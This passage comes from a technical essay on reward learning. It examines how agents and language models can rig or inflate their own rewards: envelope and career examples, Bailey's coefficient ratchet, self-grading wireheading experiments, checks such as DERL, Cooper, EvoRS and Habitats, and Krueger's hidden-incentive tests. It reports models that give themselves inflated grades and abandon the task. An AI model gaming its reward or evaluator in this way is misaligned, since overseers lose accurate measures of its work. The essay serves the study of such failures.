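A designer can also change the learning process so that the agent can't influence it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If that means the reward somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If it means whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it means what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what would have been there otherwise.

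The general recipe is to choose a fixed default policy, π₀, and to use the reward functions that would have resulted from following it:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

This works for any reward-learning process, but the agent has to predict what would have happened under a policy that it isn't following.

For RULE, the remedy would mean updating the coefficients from the coins that Ents would have collected under some default policy. In a simulation, this could be done literally, by running a second ecosystem in parallel and copying its updates. The obvious default is the policy the experiments began with, but every population with that policy frozen died out as the coin supply rose. From then on, the second ecosystem would have had no births and supplied no updates. To avoid this, the default policy would have to survive unforeseen changes, which is the problem RULE was meant to solve.

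### The career example as an experiment

The same paper tests these ideas with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The world is a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north and a stethoscope one square to its south. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. A banker's reward is 10 for reaching the money, a doctor's is 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1 from either. If the agent hasn't asked either parent, its reward is the average of the banker's and the doctor's.

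The standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it asks, while the counterfactual agent uses what the mother would say, because its default policy is to walk straight to her. Both agents are also scored against the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Value by its own reward | Value by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
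| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, return for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the result is close to what people fear from a self-adjusting reward. Asking would turn the agent into a doctor, which would earn it at most 1, so it doesn't ask. It scores more than five times as high as the counterfactual agent by its own reward, but by the correct reward it achieves nothing and is penalized for one move.

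When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent asks the mother even though her answer never varies. It takes five moves to reach her and come back for the money, when one move would have been enough. The extra moves lower the total reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

Q-learning involves no planning and no understanding of how the agent gets its goals, so rigging doesn't require a sophisticated learner. But the set-up made rigging easy to find. The agent had only 36 possible states, one for each combination of 12 squares and three beliefs about its reward. The learner could tell these beliefs apart, so it could find out directly that being a banker yields more reward than being a doctor. It also started again after each episode of at most ten steps. Ents never start again, and the network that controls them doesn't receive their coefficients as inputs.

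### A ratchet that needs no intention

Under RULE, a coefficient can also rise without any change in behaviour, because an Ent's accumulated reward already includes the coefficient. Bailey's appendix supports this by dividing accumulated reward by θ to get a number of items.

Suppose that every mother in a lineage gives birth at the same age and has collected c coins by then. Its accumulated reward is θc and its surplus is θc − E, where E is the expectation for that age. If the surplus is positive, θ rises by β and E rises by α, so the daughter's surplus will be

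(θ + β)c − (E + α) = (θc − E) + (βc − α)

The surplus therefore changes by βc − α per generation. If βc is greater than α, each upward step makes the next one more secure.

In an invented example with c = 10, β = 0.01, θ = 0.3 and E = 2.85, the first mother has a surplus of 0.15.

| Generation | θ if α = 0.05 | Surplus | θ if α = 0.2 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
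| 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 3.65 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

With the smaller α, the reward from coins rises from 3 to 10 over 70 generations, although every mother collects the same ten coins. With the larger α, the expectation catches up after two steps, and the coefficient then alternates between 0.31 and 0.32.

Learning would make the ratchet stronger. A higher coefficient trains Ents to collect more coins, and each additional coin adds the full θ to the surplus. At a coefficient of 0.3, one more coin per mother has the same effect as six generations of the ratchet with α = 0.05.

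The ratchet also works in reverse. If the expectation starts at 3.15, the first mother falls short by 0.15. With α = 0.05, the shortfall grows by 0.05 per generation, and the coefficient reaches zero after 30 generations. So the ratchet amplifies the first deviation from the expectation, whether that leads to more reward or less.

### The ratchet with Bailey's step sizes

In Bailey's simulation, Ents give birth at various ages. Each update changes the expectation for only one 20-second age bin, but a higher coefficient raises the accumulated reward in every bin. Let n be the sum, over all the bins, of the number of items an Ent has typically collected by that age. Each upward update then changes the surplus, also summed over the bins, by βn − α.

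This probably explains why coefficients ran to their limits above a threshold step size. Bailey's printed formula for that threshold, T/n², doesn't fit the published step sizes. For food, T (the summed expectations) is 15.5 and n is 62 kilograms, so the threshold would be 0.004, but Bailey used a step of 0.0095. The numbers fit if one of the two n's stands for 25, the number of generations over which Bailey wanted rewards to adjust. Since Bailey also sets α to T/25, the threshold then becomes α/n, the point at which βn equals α and the ratchet starts.

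The last two columns of this table follow from Bailey's published values by arithmetic and do not appear in the paper.

| Component | β | α | n | βn as a share of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.0095 | 0.62 | 62 kg | 95% |
| Reproduction | 0.005 | 0.829 | 20.7 | 12.5% |
| Cakes | 0.0038 | 0.00187 | 0.47 | 95% |
| Service | 0.0038 | 0.0125 | 3.1 | 95% |
| Skill | 0.0038 | 0.0183 | 4.6 | 95% |
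| Coins | 0.0114 | 0.00113 | 0.094 | 95% |

Only reproduction had a wide margin. For the other five components, the expectation outpaced the coefficient by about 5 percent, and that margin held only while Ents behaved as they did when Bailey measured n. If they collected 6 percent more of something, βn would exceed α. Under the slow rise, the coin supply had grown 6 percent within the first minute, and coin collection at first kept pace with it. The coin coefficient was therefore probably exposed to the ratchet from early in the run.

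One reason for caution about these figures is that the calculation treats births as evenly spread over the age bins. If births cluster at a few ages, the expectations for those ages rise faster and the ratchet is weaker.

The value of n for coins also looks about a hundred times too small. At the baseline supply, roughly 100 Ents share one coin per second, so each should have about one coin by the age of 100 seconds, and n should be around 10. Bailey divides currency amounts by 100 before passing them to the network, and the table may use the same scaling. If only the table is wrong, the margin is still 5 percent, but if the simulation used the same α, there was almost no margin.

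On either reading, the conditions for a runaway existed in the coins challenge. But the coefficient fell in the surviving populations, so the ratchet can explain the size of the change but not its direction.

### Language models that grade themselves

The most direct experimental support comes from *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), in which language models set their own rewards. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through implanted electrodes.

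Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- in the control condition, the model gave an answer, and its reward was an external score for that answer;
- in the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score;
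- in the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from linking the grade to the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. In the selfgrade condition, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

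Decoupling the grade from the reward reduced inflation but did not eliminate it on summaries, where it was still about 0.55 in the honest condition. On the other two tasks, it was close to zero or negative. So the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries, and the rest is overconfidence that was present without that link. Some of that overconfidence may come from the external score, ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference version, and even good summaries rarely score close to 1.

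Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because the task is ambiguous. Another, simpler explanation is that a grade can't exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.8 can inflate its grades by at most 0.2, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. A model can inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the selfgrade condition.

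A short proof in the paper explains why the models learned this so readily. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a model always earns 1 by giving itself full marks, and that honest work earns at most r < 1 on average. Full marks at every step are worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. One step of honest work followed by full marks forever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r for any γ. Inflating its grades therefore earns a model more reward whether only the next reward counts or later ones count too.

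The selfgrade condition was a severe test because nothing in it rewarded accuracy, so it isn't surprising that Llama mostly stopped doing the task. The experiment was also limited, because the rule that turned grades into rewards never changed. It shows that ordinary training finds a loophole that raises reward immediately, which is weaker than showing that it would find one that works by changing future rewards.

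### Whether training would find the gain

The main objection to the hijacking view, based on this difference, is that a gain from tampering can exist without training ever finding it. Everitt and colleagues accept part of this point. They draw a diagram of which variables can affect which others. If no path leads from an agent's actions through its reward function to its reward, the agent can't gain from tampering. If there is such a path, the agent might gain, but the diagram can't establish that it would. The theorems about riggable processes likewise describe the best policy for an agent that knows how the process works, and training often stops well short of that policy.

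The Ents with fixed rewards died out before finding a policy that gave more reward. The gain from raising a coefficient would have been much harder to find. A coin gives a reward of 0.3 at once. If it tips a mother into surplus, it also adds 0.0114 to the value of each coin collected after the next birth. With Bailey's discount factor, an extra 0.0114 that arrives ten seconds later is worth about 0.00007 now, roughly 4,000 times less than the coin's immediate reward. A learner is unlikely to detect such a small effect in a noisy ecosystem.

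More capable learners might be better at hijacking their reward. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering mainly from systems capable enough to make use of it, but they leave open whether this takes advanced causal reasoning, since systems can often do something well before they understand it. A learner with a longer horizon would also discount the gain from tampering less.

The objection is weaker against the ratchet, because it works even if the learner never discovers that its behaviour affects the coefficients. The ratchet requires only a run of mothers who receive more reward than expected. Whether such a run lasts depends on whether the Ents that collect the most reward also keep breeding.

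## The view that survival and outside checks prevent hijacking

An Ent that chases coins has less time to eat and find mates. Bailey suggests that this limits how far a population can drive up its own reward. A lineage that raises its coin coefficient by collecting more coins will leave fewer descendants than its neighbours, and its coefficients will die out. Engineers can apply the same reasoning to systems without births or deaths. If a reward's survival depends on a measure that the updating process can't alter, a reward that rises without better performance should be removed.

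### What an inflated reward costs

Small reproductive losses add up over many generations. The coin coefficient needs at least 62 upward steps to climb from 0.3 to its cap of 1. Suppose each step makes a lineage spend slightly more time on coins, so that it leaves 0.2 percent fewer daughters per generation for each step it has taken. It then leaves 2 percent fewer daughters after the tenth step and about 12 percent fewer after the last. By the time the coefficient reaches the cap, the lineage is less than 2 percent of the size it would otherwise have been.

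This invented example assumes that each lineage is harmed by its own inflated reward. In RULE, all Ents use one policy, so the whole population shares the harm. Selection therefore acts more on the behaviour that raised the coefficient than on the coefficient itself. An experiment with separate policies for each agent would test Bailey's argument better.

The argument also applies only to rewards that change behaviour. While the ratchet raises a coefficient without changing behaviour, mothers breed equally well whether a coin gives a reward of 0.3 or 1. This inflation is harmless until the policy responds to it. Survival may then act too slowly to save the population, as it did when the supply of poison rose quickly.

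### Rewards chosen for the fitness they produce

The idea that survival shapes reward is much older than RULE. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population in which each agent inherited two neural networks. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes an evaluation network that produced the agent's reward and stayed fixed for life, and an action network that chose its behaviour and could learn. Rewards changed only through inheritance and mutation. Earning a lot of reward therefore can't make an agent's reward function give higher rewards, and the agent can affect the next generation's rewards only through the number of offspring it leaves.

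Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned the idea into a definition in 2009. In the version that Abrantes and colleagues adapted from their work, the best reward function is

R* = argmax_R E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's policy as it learns to maximise its reward function R, and F is the resulting fitness. Evolution selects R for its effect on F. A reward function that gives a million points for sitting still therefore does badly, because the agent sits still and starves.

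Singh and colleagues exhaustively searched a space of reward functions and found that a good reward function can differ from the fitness measure. For instance, a learner that heavily discounts future rewards might never learn to pursue offspring that arrive much later, but it could learn to eat if eating is rewarded immediately.

Muszyński and colleagues tried a similar selection process in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's own paddle. Each candidate reward assigned a value of 0 or 1 to each region, which made eight candidates, and the agent received that value for every time step the ball spent there. A separate agent trained on each candidate. After every million steps, the selection process measured how well the agents did at three goals (winning points, losing points and prolonging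 rallies) and dropped the worst reward for each goal.

One candidate gave a reward of 1 wherever the ball was, so its agent received the maximum reward at every step whatever it did, and learned nothing useful. The search discarded this candidate for all three goals. For winning, it kept the reward for getting the ball past the opponent. For long rallies, it kept a reward for every ball position except behind the agent's own paddle. For losing, it kept a reward that was always zero, since an agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point.

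So the amount of reward an agent received did not protect its reward function from elimination. This was an easy case, though, because there were only eight candidates and an agent's behaviour could not change what its reward function gave. The search also broke ties at random, and the candidate that always gave a reward of 1 was about as likely to lose as the one that never gave any.

### Making the reward equal to fitness

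Abrantes and colleagues remove the slow outer loop by writing fitness directly into the reward. At every time step, a living agent i receives

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where the sum covers all living agents, including itself, and k is the fraction of genes that two agents share. An agent with two living children, each carrying half its genes, receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 if it has no other relatives. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies discounted. No behaviour can raise this reward without putting more copies of the agent's genes into the world.

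The new reward was tested on a grid where five families gathered food, attacked one another and reproduced. The comparison method was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that scores whole policies by family size and ignores the individual actions that led to it. Agents trained on the new reward formed larger populations and lived longer. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. However, CMA-ES was not built for settings in which one family's fitness depends on what the others learn.

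The agents first learned to attack everyone they met, then to gather enough food to reproduce, and then to spare their relatives. Finally, old and infertile agents began letting younger relatives eat them, which passed on their stored food. The population grew and the average lifespan fell.

The last stage was a success in terms of fitness, but a designer who wanted long-lived agents would have called it reward hacking. Survival and reproduction protect other goals only as far as those goals help agents survive and reproduce.

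This method also avoids hijacking by giving up reward updating. The reward function is fixed and comes from outside the agents, and the program has to read every agent's genes to calculate the reward. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible only in a simulation.

### Success on held-out tasks

Designers who want something other than survival can select rewards by measuring it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, do this with two language models, one that writes rewards and one that learns from them. Their method, DERL, repeats four steps:

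1. A small model called the proposer writes eight reward formulas. Each formula combines four ready-made measures using weights and arithmetic.
2. Each formula trains its own policy on 80 percent of the training tasks.
3. The program measures each policy's success rate on the other 20 percent.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write formulas whose policies beat the average of the eight.

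When the search is over, a fresh policy trains with the chosen formula and takes a test on tasks that the search never used.

The proposer does not benefit from proposing a formula that gives large rewards. The inner loop subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so multiplying a formula by 100 has no effect on training. The outer loop uses success instead of reward.

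One early formula shows how the check works. In the household tasks, g₁ is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 if it fails, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average scores for its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. The proposer wrote

g₁(g₂ − 1)/2 + 2(g₃ + 1)(g₄ − 1)/3

Neither term can be positive, and completing the task lowers the reward unless every early step was perfect. The policy trained on this formula completed none of the validation tasks, so the formula scored zero. Three of the first eight formulas scored zero, either because of flaws like this or because they would not run. By the fourth round, the worst of the eight formulas produced a success rate of 82 percent.

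The table gives final test results in percent. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, ScienceWorld has school science experiments, and MATH has mathematics problems. The first two columns cover task types that were absent from training.

| Reward | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 29.7 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Equal average of all four measures | 30.5 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
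| RLVMR, the best earlier method | 56.3 | 26.5 | – |
| DERL, one formula | 65.0 | 30.1 | 60.5 |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 76.4 | 31.3 | 60.9 |

The MATH experiments used four reward measures: a correct final answer, an answer in the required box, visible step labels, and the right answer appearing anywhere in the text. Training on the equal average of these measures scored 4.2 percentage points lower than rewarding correct answers alone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the policy traded reasoning for formatting. DERL's outer loop avoided this loss by choosing different weights for the same four measures.

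They also tested whether the search could correct for a faulty measure. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, they reversed the measure for boxed answers so that it penalised correct formatting. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which turned the penalty back into a reward. The final policy scored 77.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent with the measure intact and 75.8 percent with a reward for correctness alone.

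The protection weakens on tasks unlike those used in the check. With a new reward formula each round, DERL reached 98.2 percent on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but only 31.3 percent on new types. The validation tasks came from the same pool as the training tasks, so validation scores couldn't identify which formulas would also work on new types of task.

The check is also noisy and takes a lot of compute. The proposer wrote one formula three times in the same round, and the policies trained on it scored 87.5, 89.3 and 87.9 percent. So validation can weed out formulas that fail, but it ranks the working ones much less reliably. A full search for one formula took between 40 and 128 training runs.

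### Updating the reward during training

DERL keeps each reward formula fixed while a policy trains on it. Cooper, a method from Hong and colleagues, retrains the reward model at every step on the policy's own solutions. If any influence by the policy over its reward were enough to cause hijacking, Cooper should have been especially vulnerable.

It held up much better than a fixed reward model. Hong and colleagues trained a small Llama model and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Training against the fixed reward model reduced its accuracy from 38.5 to 24.8 percent, while training with Cooper raised it to 42.7 percent. A small Qwen model showed the same pattern. With the fixed reward model, its reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as its accuracy on MATH problems collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. (The paper gives Qwen's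 average after the collapse as 38.9 percent, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

The reward model's benchmark accuracy, the usual measure of its quality, hardly improved. It was 89.4 percent before this training and about 89.7 percent throughout it. Updating seems to have fixed the particular weaknesses that the policy was exploiting, which would barely change accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers.

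It is less clear how much of the protection came from updating the reward model. Cooper also relies on a rule-based checker that the policy can't change. When Hong and colleagues used that checker alone as the reward, Llama reached 42.2 percent, only half a point below Cooper. They did not try updating the reward model without the checker, so the checker may account for most of the benefit.

Tasks such as creative writing have no such checker. For these tasks, *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model, called the designer, revise the reward every five training steps. The reward is a small program in which some parts grade a response and others combine the grades. The designer reads recent responses and their grades, identifies a weakness in the reward and proposes several repairs. *EvoRS* then applies the old and new versions of the reward to the same recent responses.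 A repair is adopted if it corrects the problem cases, leaves good responses' rewards unchanged and still separates better answers from worse ones. If no repair passes, the old reward stays.

Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with two methods that use fixed grading criteria, RLAIF and RaR, and two that update only the criteria, RLER and OpenRS. In a separate audit, auditors counted known hacking patterns in the outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. The designer never saw the audit's categories.

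| Method | What changes during training | Hacking rate, writing (%) | Hacking rate, role-play (%) | Role-play quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 7.7 | 6.06 | 60.9 |
| RLAIF | Nothing | 13.8 | 7.43 | 59.9 |
| RaR | Nothing | 14.7 | 8.52 | 60.0 |
| RLER | Criteria | 11.0 | 9.58 | 59.6 |
| OpenRS | Criteria | 10.1 | 8.83 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring and how scores combine | 6.5 | 5.25 | 65.7 |

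Updating a reward does not by itself reduce hacking. In role-play, the two methods that updated their criteria had higher hacking rates than the two that changed nothing. EvoRS was the only method to finish below the original model's rate on either task.

Li and colleagues also took the final reward program from an EvoRS run and used it unchanged from the start of a new one. Role-play quality fell to 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9. A reward that suits a policy late in training may work badly at the start, which is a good reason to keep updating the reward. Removing the comparison between candidate repairs lowered the role-play score by 3.2 points but barely changed the writing score.

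That comparison is a weaker check than DERL's because there are no correct answers to compare against. The designer's diagnosis determines which cases count as problems. The audit was independent, but it was used only to measure the results, not to choose rewards. It would also have missed any form of hacking outside its predefined categories.

### Is Habitats' test an outside check?

The Google DeepMind system described in *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) has even less outside guidance, because its rewards serve no stated task. It maintains a population of reward programs, each paired with a policy trained on it. One language model decides which rewards to build on and suggests changes, and another writes the code. In the simulated robot environments, the system discards the standard task rewards.

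After each round of training, the program tries every policy on every reward. A policy-reward pair survives only if its own policy scores highest on its reward and beats random play. In this invented example, only pair A survives.

| Policy | Score on reward A | Score on reward B | Score on reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9,000 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 8,000 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Random play | 5 | 1,000 | 7 |

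Reward B gives scores in the thousands, but policy A scores higher on it than policy B does. Policy C beats the other two on its own reward but loses to random play. Large numbers give a reward no advantage because the test compares scores only within a column. The program also rescales each column to between 0 and 1 before measuring how good and how varied the population is.

The test rules out the crudest kind of inflation. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does, like the Pong reward that was always 1, would fail because random play would earn as much. But a reward for useless coins would pass if its own policy collected more of them than any other policy and more than random play, so Habitats could keep the reward that starved the Ents.

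The test measures whether a reward teaches a distinctive behaviour, not whether the behaviour is good. One surviving pair taught a simulated cheetah to gallop backwards, which is a fine result for a system meant to discover varied skills but would be a failure if the goal were to run forwards.

A reward's survival also depends on which other rewards are present. In one run of a card game, a policy trained on arithmetic patterns also did well on several other rewards and eliminated their specialists, even though those reward programs had not become any worse. The population had a narrower range of behaviours until the language models wrote new rewards.

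Bolouri and colleagues made one comparison outside the population, using ten card tasks they had fixed before evolution began. They took 15 surviving policies from each run and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 practice games, the Habitats controller won 62 percent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch on the individual tasks for 20,000 games. The figure was 53 percent without the model that plans changes and 47 percent with rewards written independently of one another.

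These results suggest that the surviving policies had learned something useful. They don't show that the survival test was responsible, because all three versions used it. The ten tasks were an outside measurement taken afterwards and had no influence on which rewards survived, so Habitats has only an internal test to prevent hijacking.

### When the check has a flaw

An outside check can itself become a target of optimization. Suppose an outer loop selects rewards by a score that gives equal weight to accuracy and neat formatting. One reward produces a policy with 60 percent accuracy and 70 percent neatness, for a score of 65. Another produces 55 percent accuracy and 99 percent neatness, for a score of 77. The outer loop selects the second reward, repeating the trade of accuracy for formatting that hurt DERL's averaged reward on MATH. Google warns about weighted scores for the same reason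 in its guidance for AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs against an automatic evaluator.

Survival can also be a flawed check, at least in a simulation. The Ents that exploited Bailey's early sign error by racing in circles had less need to find food, so selection would have favoured the exploit. Only a person looking at the behaviour could tell that something was wrong.

One argument for outside checks is that an outer loop usually searches far less than an inner one. DERL tried at most 128 formulas in a search for a single reward, while each policy made a great many attempts at its tasks. With so few trials, a proposer may miss a flaw that a policy would soon find. This advantage would shrink as computing became cheaper and searches grew longer.

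A harder problem arises when the policy and its evaluator share a blind spot. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators inevitably reduce a complicated aim to a simple score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument might both get full marks. If the evaluator learns from examples that contain the same confusion, updating it won't help, because the update has no error to correct. Wang and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about training in general and do not test it on a system like Cooper.

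Cooper's design shows how hijacking could happen despite an outside check. The checker tests only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning can still serve as a good example, and the reward model gets no signal that the reasoning was bad. The checker also accepts a few wrong answers. If the policy drifted towards such answers, the updates would train the reward model to score them highly.

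Hong and colleagues' benchmarks also grade only the answer, so they would catch a policy whose answers stopped matching the reference solutions, but not one that kept giving right answers for bad reasons.

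## Which process would gain from changing the reward?

The two views first disagree about which process, if any, would gain from raising a reward coefficient. An agent that can steer a riggable reward can gain by doing so, but a learning algorithm may never find that gain. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the first published tests of which algorithms find such gains.

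A learner's behaviour can change the data it will meet later. For instance, a program that recommends news articles can raise its accuracy by predicting readers' clicks better, or by changing its readers until their clicks are easier to predict. The same problem arises when an agent's behaviour raises a reward coefficient, because what the agent does now affects how much reward the same actions bring later.

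### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. A learning algorithm reveals the incentive if, given enough capacity and training, it would produce that behaviour more often than chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

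If some readers are easier to predict than others, the news program has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. An algorithm that learns only from its accuracy on the current reader hides this incentive. One that compares whole recommenders over a longer period may reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on it, perhaps because driving readers away is hard to learn or because better predictions increase its reward more.

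If the coefficients don't run away in an experiment on a system like RULE, the algorithm may be hiding the incentive, or it may be revealing it to learners that are too weak to exploit it. A stronger learner of the same kind would change the outcome only in the second case. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

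Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, because it can still happen by accident. For example, a coefficient can ratchet upwards even when no process gains from the rise.

### A worse guess now for an easier target later

In the first test, a learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other is exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

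Suppose the second number normally has a variance of 1. A guess just above 0.5 for the first number raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. The high guess therefore reduces the total expected squared error over the two steps, but it is a mistake if only the current step counts.

Krueger and colleagues first trained the learner by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each guess to reduce the current error. It passed the test, almost never sacrificing accuracy now for an easier target later. They then added population-based training as an outer loop:

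1. Many learners train in parallel for an interval of T steps.
2. The program scores each learner by its error on the last step of the interval.
3. Copies of the best 20 percent replace the worst 20 percent.
4. The program randomly changes every learner's learning rate, which sets how large its adjustments are.

The learners often failed with this outer loop and a large population, although the error measure and the inner learning algorithm were unchanged. Population-based training copies the guesses as well as the learning rates, so a learner that happens to guess high can spread directly.

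### A dilemma against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 on the current step and lowers it by 1 on the next. An agent that keeps cooperating averages 0 per step, while one that keeps defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward counted and an agent that learns as intended should defect.

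The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The inner loop was REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, offers the explanation that the algorithm compares the rewards of actions taken from the current position and gives the policy no credit for having reached a good position. The report presents the details as uncertain. If updates depend on how far a reward exceeds expectations, a good starting position might reinforce whatever the agent does there, at least early in training.

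Adding population-based training often led the agents to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and, as they had expected, found more cooperation with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and more frequent selection creates more chances for that agent to be copied.

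### A longer view and a misleading correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms for these failures. In the simpler one, an outer loop can evaluate the results of several steps together. After ten steps, an agent that cooperated throughout earns 0 on the final step, while one that defected throughout earns −0.5. Selection then copies the cooperator, although the inner loop was training both to defect.

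But the agents also cooperated with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. The explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation correlates with higher reward even though the current action lowers that reward.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table shows each agent's action and reward over five steps.

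| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a copy of agent 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of agent 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 is still last and becomes another such copy |
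| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a copy of a cooperator |

By the payoff table, both defectors do badly at the third step, and defection soon dies out. The paper's account ends at the second step with the remark that the cycle repeats, which the table contradicts. Whether or not the cycle repeats, defection never spreads beyond two agents.

Two control experiments separated the mechanisms. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over the last T steps. REINFORCE could optimise over a longer horizon but could not exploit the correlation. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

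The other experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop, which left only the correlation. The algorithm kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action, usually chose the action with the higher average, and acted at random a tenth of the time. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main text, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. In total, ten of the 30 runs failed in this way.

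The payoffs are probably the reason. When an agent usually cooperates, most of its cooperative actions follow earlier cooperation, so cooperating earns close to zero on average. An occasional defection earns 0.5, which makes defecting look better. The agent then starts to defect, but every defection after the first earns −0.5, so cooperating soon looks better again. In the failed runs, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting were both around −0.07. In the runs that passed, they were about −0.92 and −0.45, close to the values expected from the payoff table for an agent that nearly always defects.

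These failures also required a special start. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5, and began each run as though the agent had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps, but the researchers don't rule out that they would eventually end.

Later theory helps explain why the averages hovered instead of settling. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. It calls a policy "ratifiable" if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Such a policy always exists in this setting, but some learners can't converge to one. Bell and colleagues also prove that a learner that estimates the value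 of each action, as Q-learning does, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Steady cooperation in the dilemma isn't ratifiable, because a steady cooperator could always earn more on the current step by defecting. If the theorem carries over to the dilemma, a Q-learner can cooperate most of the time but can't converge to steady cooperation.

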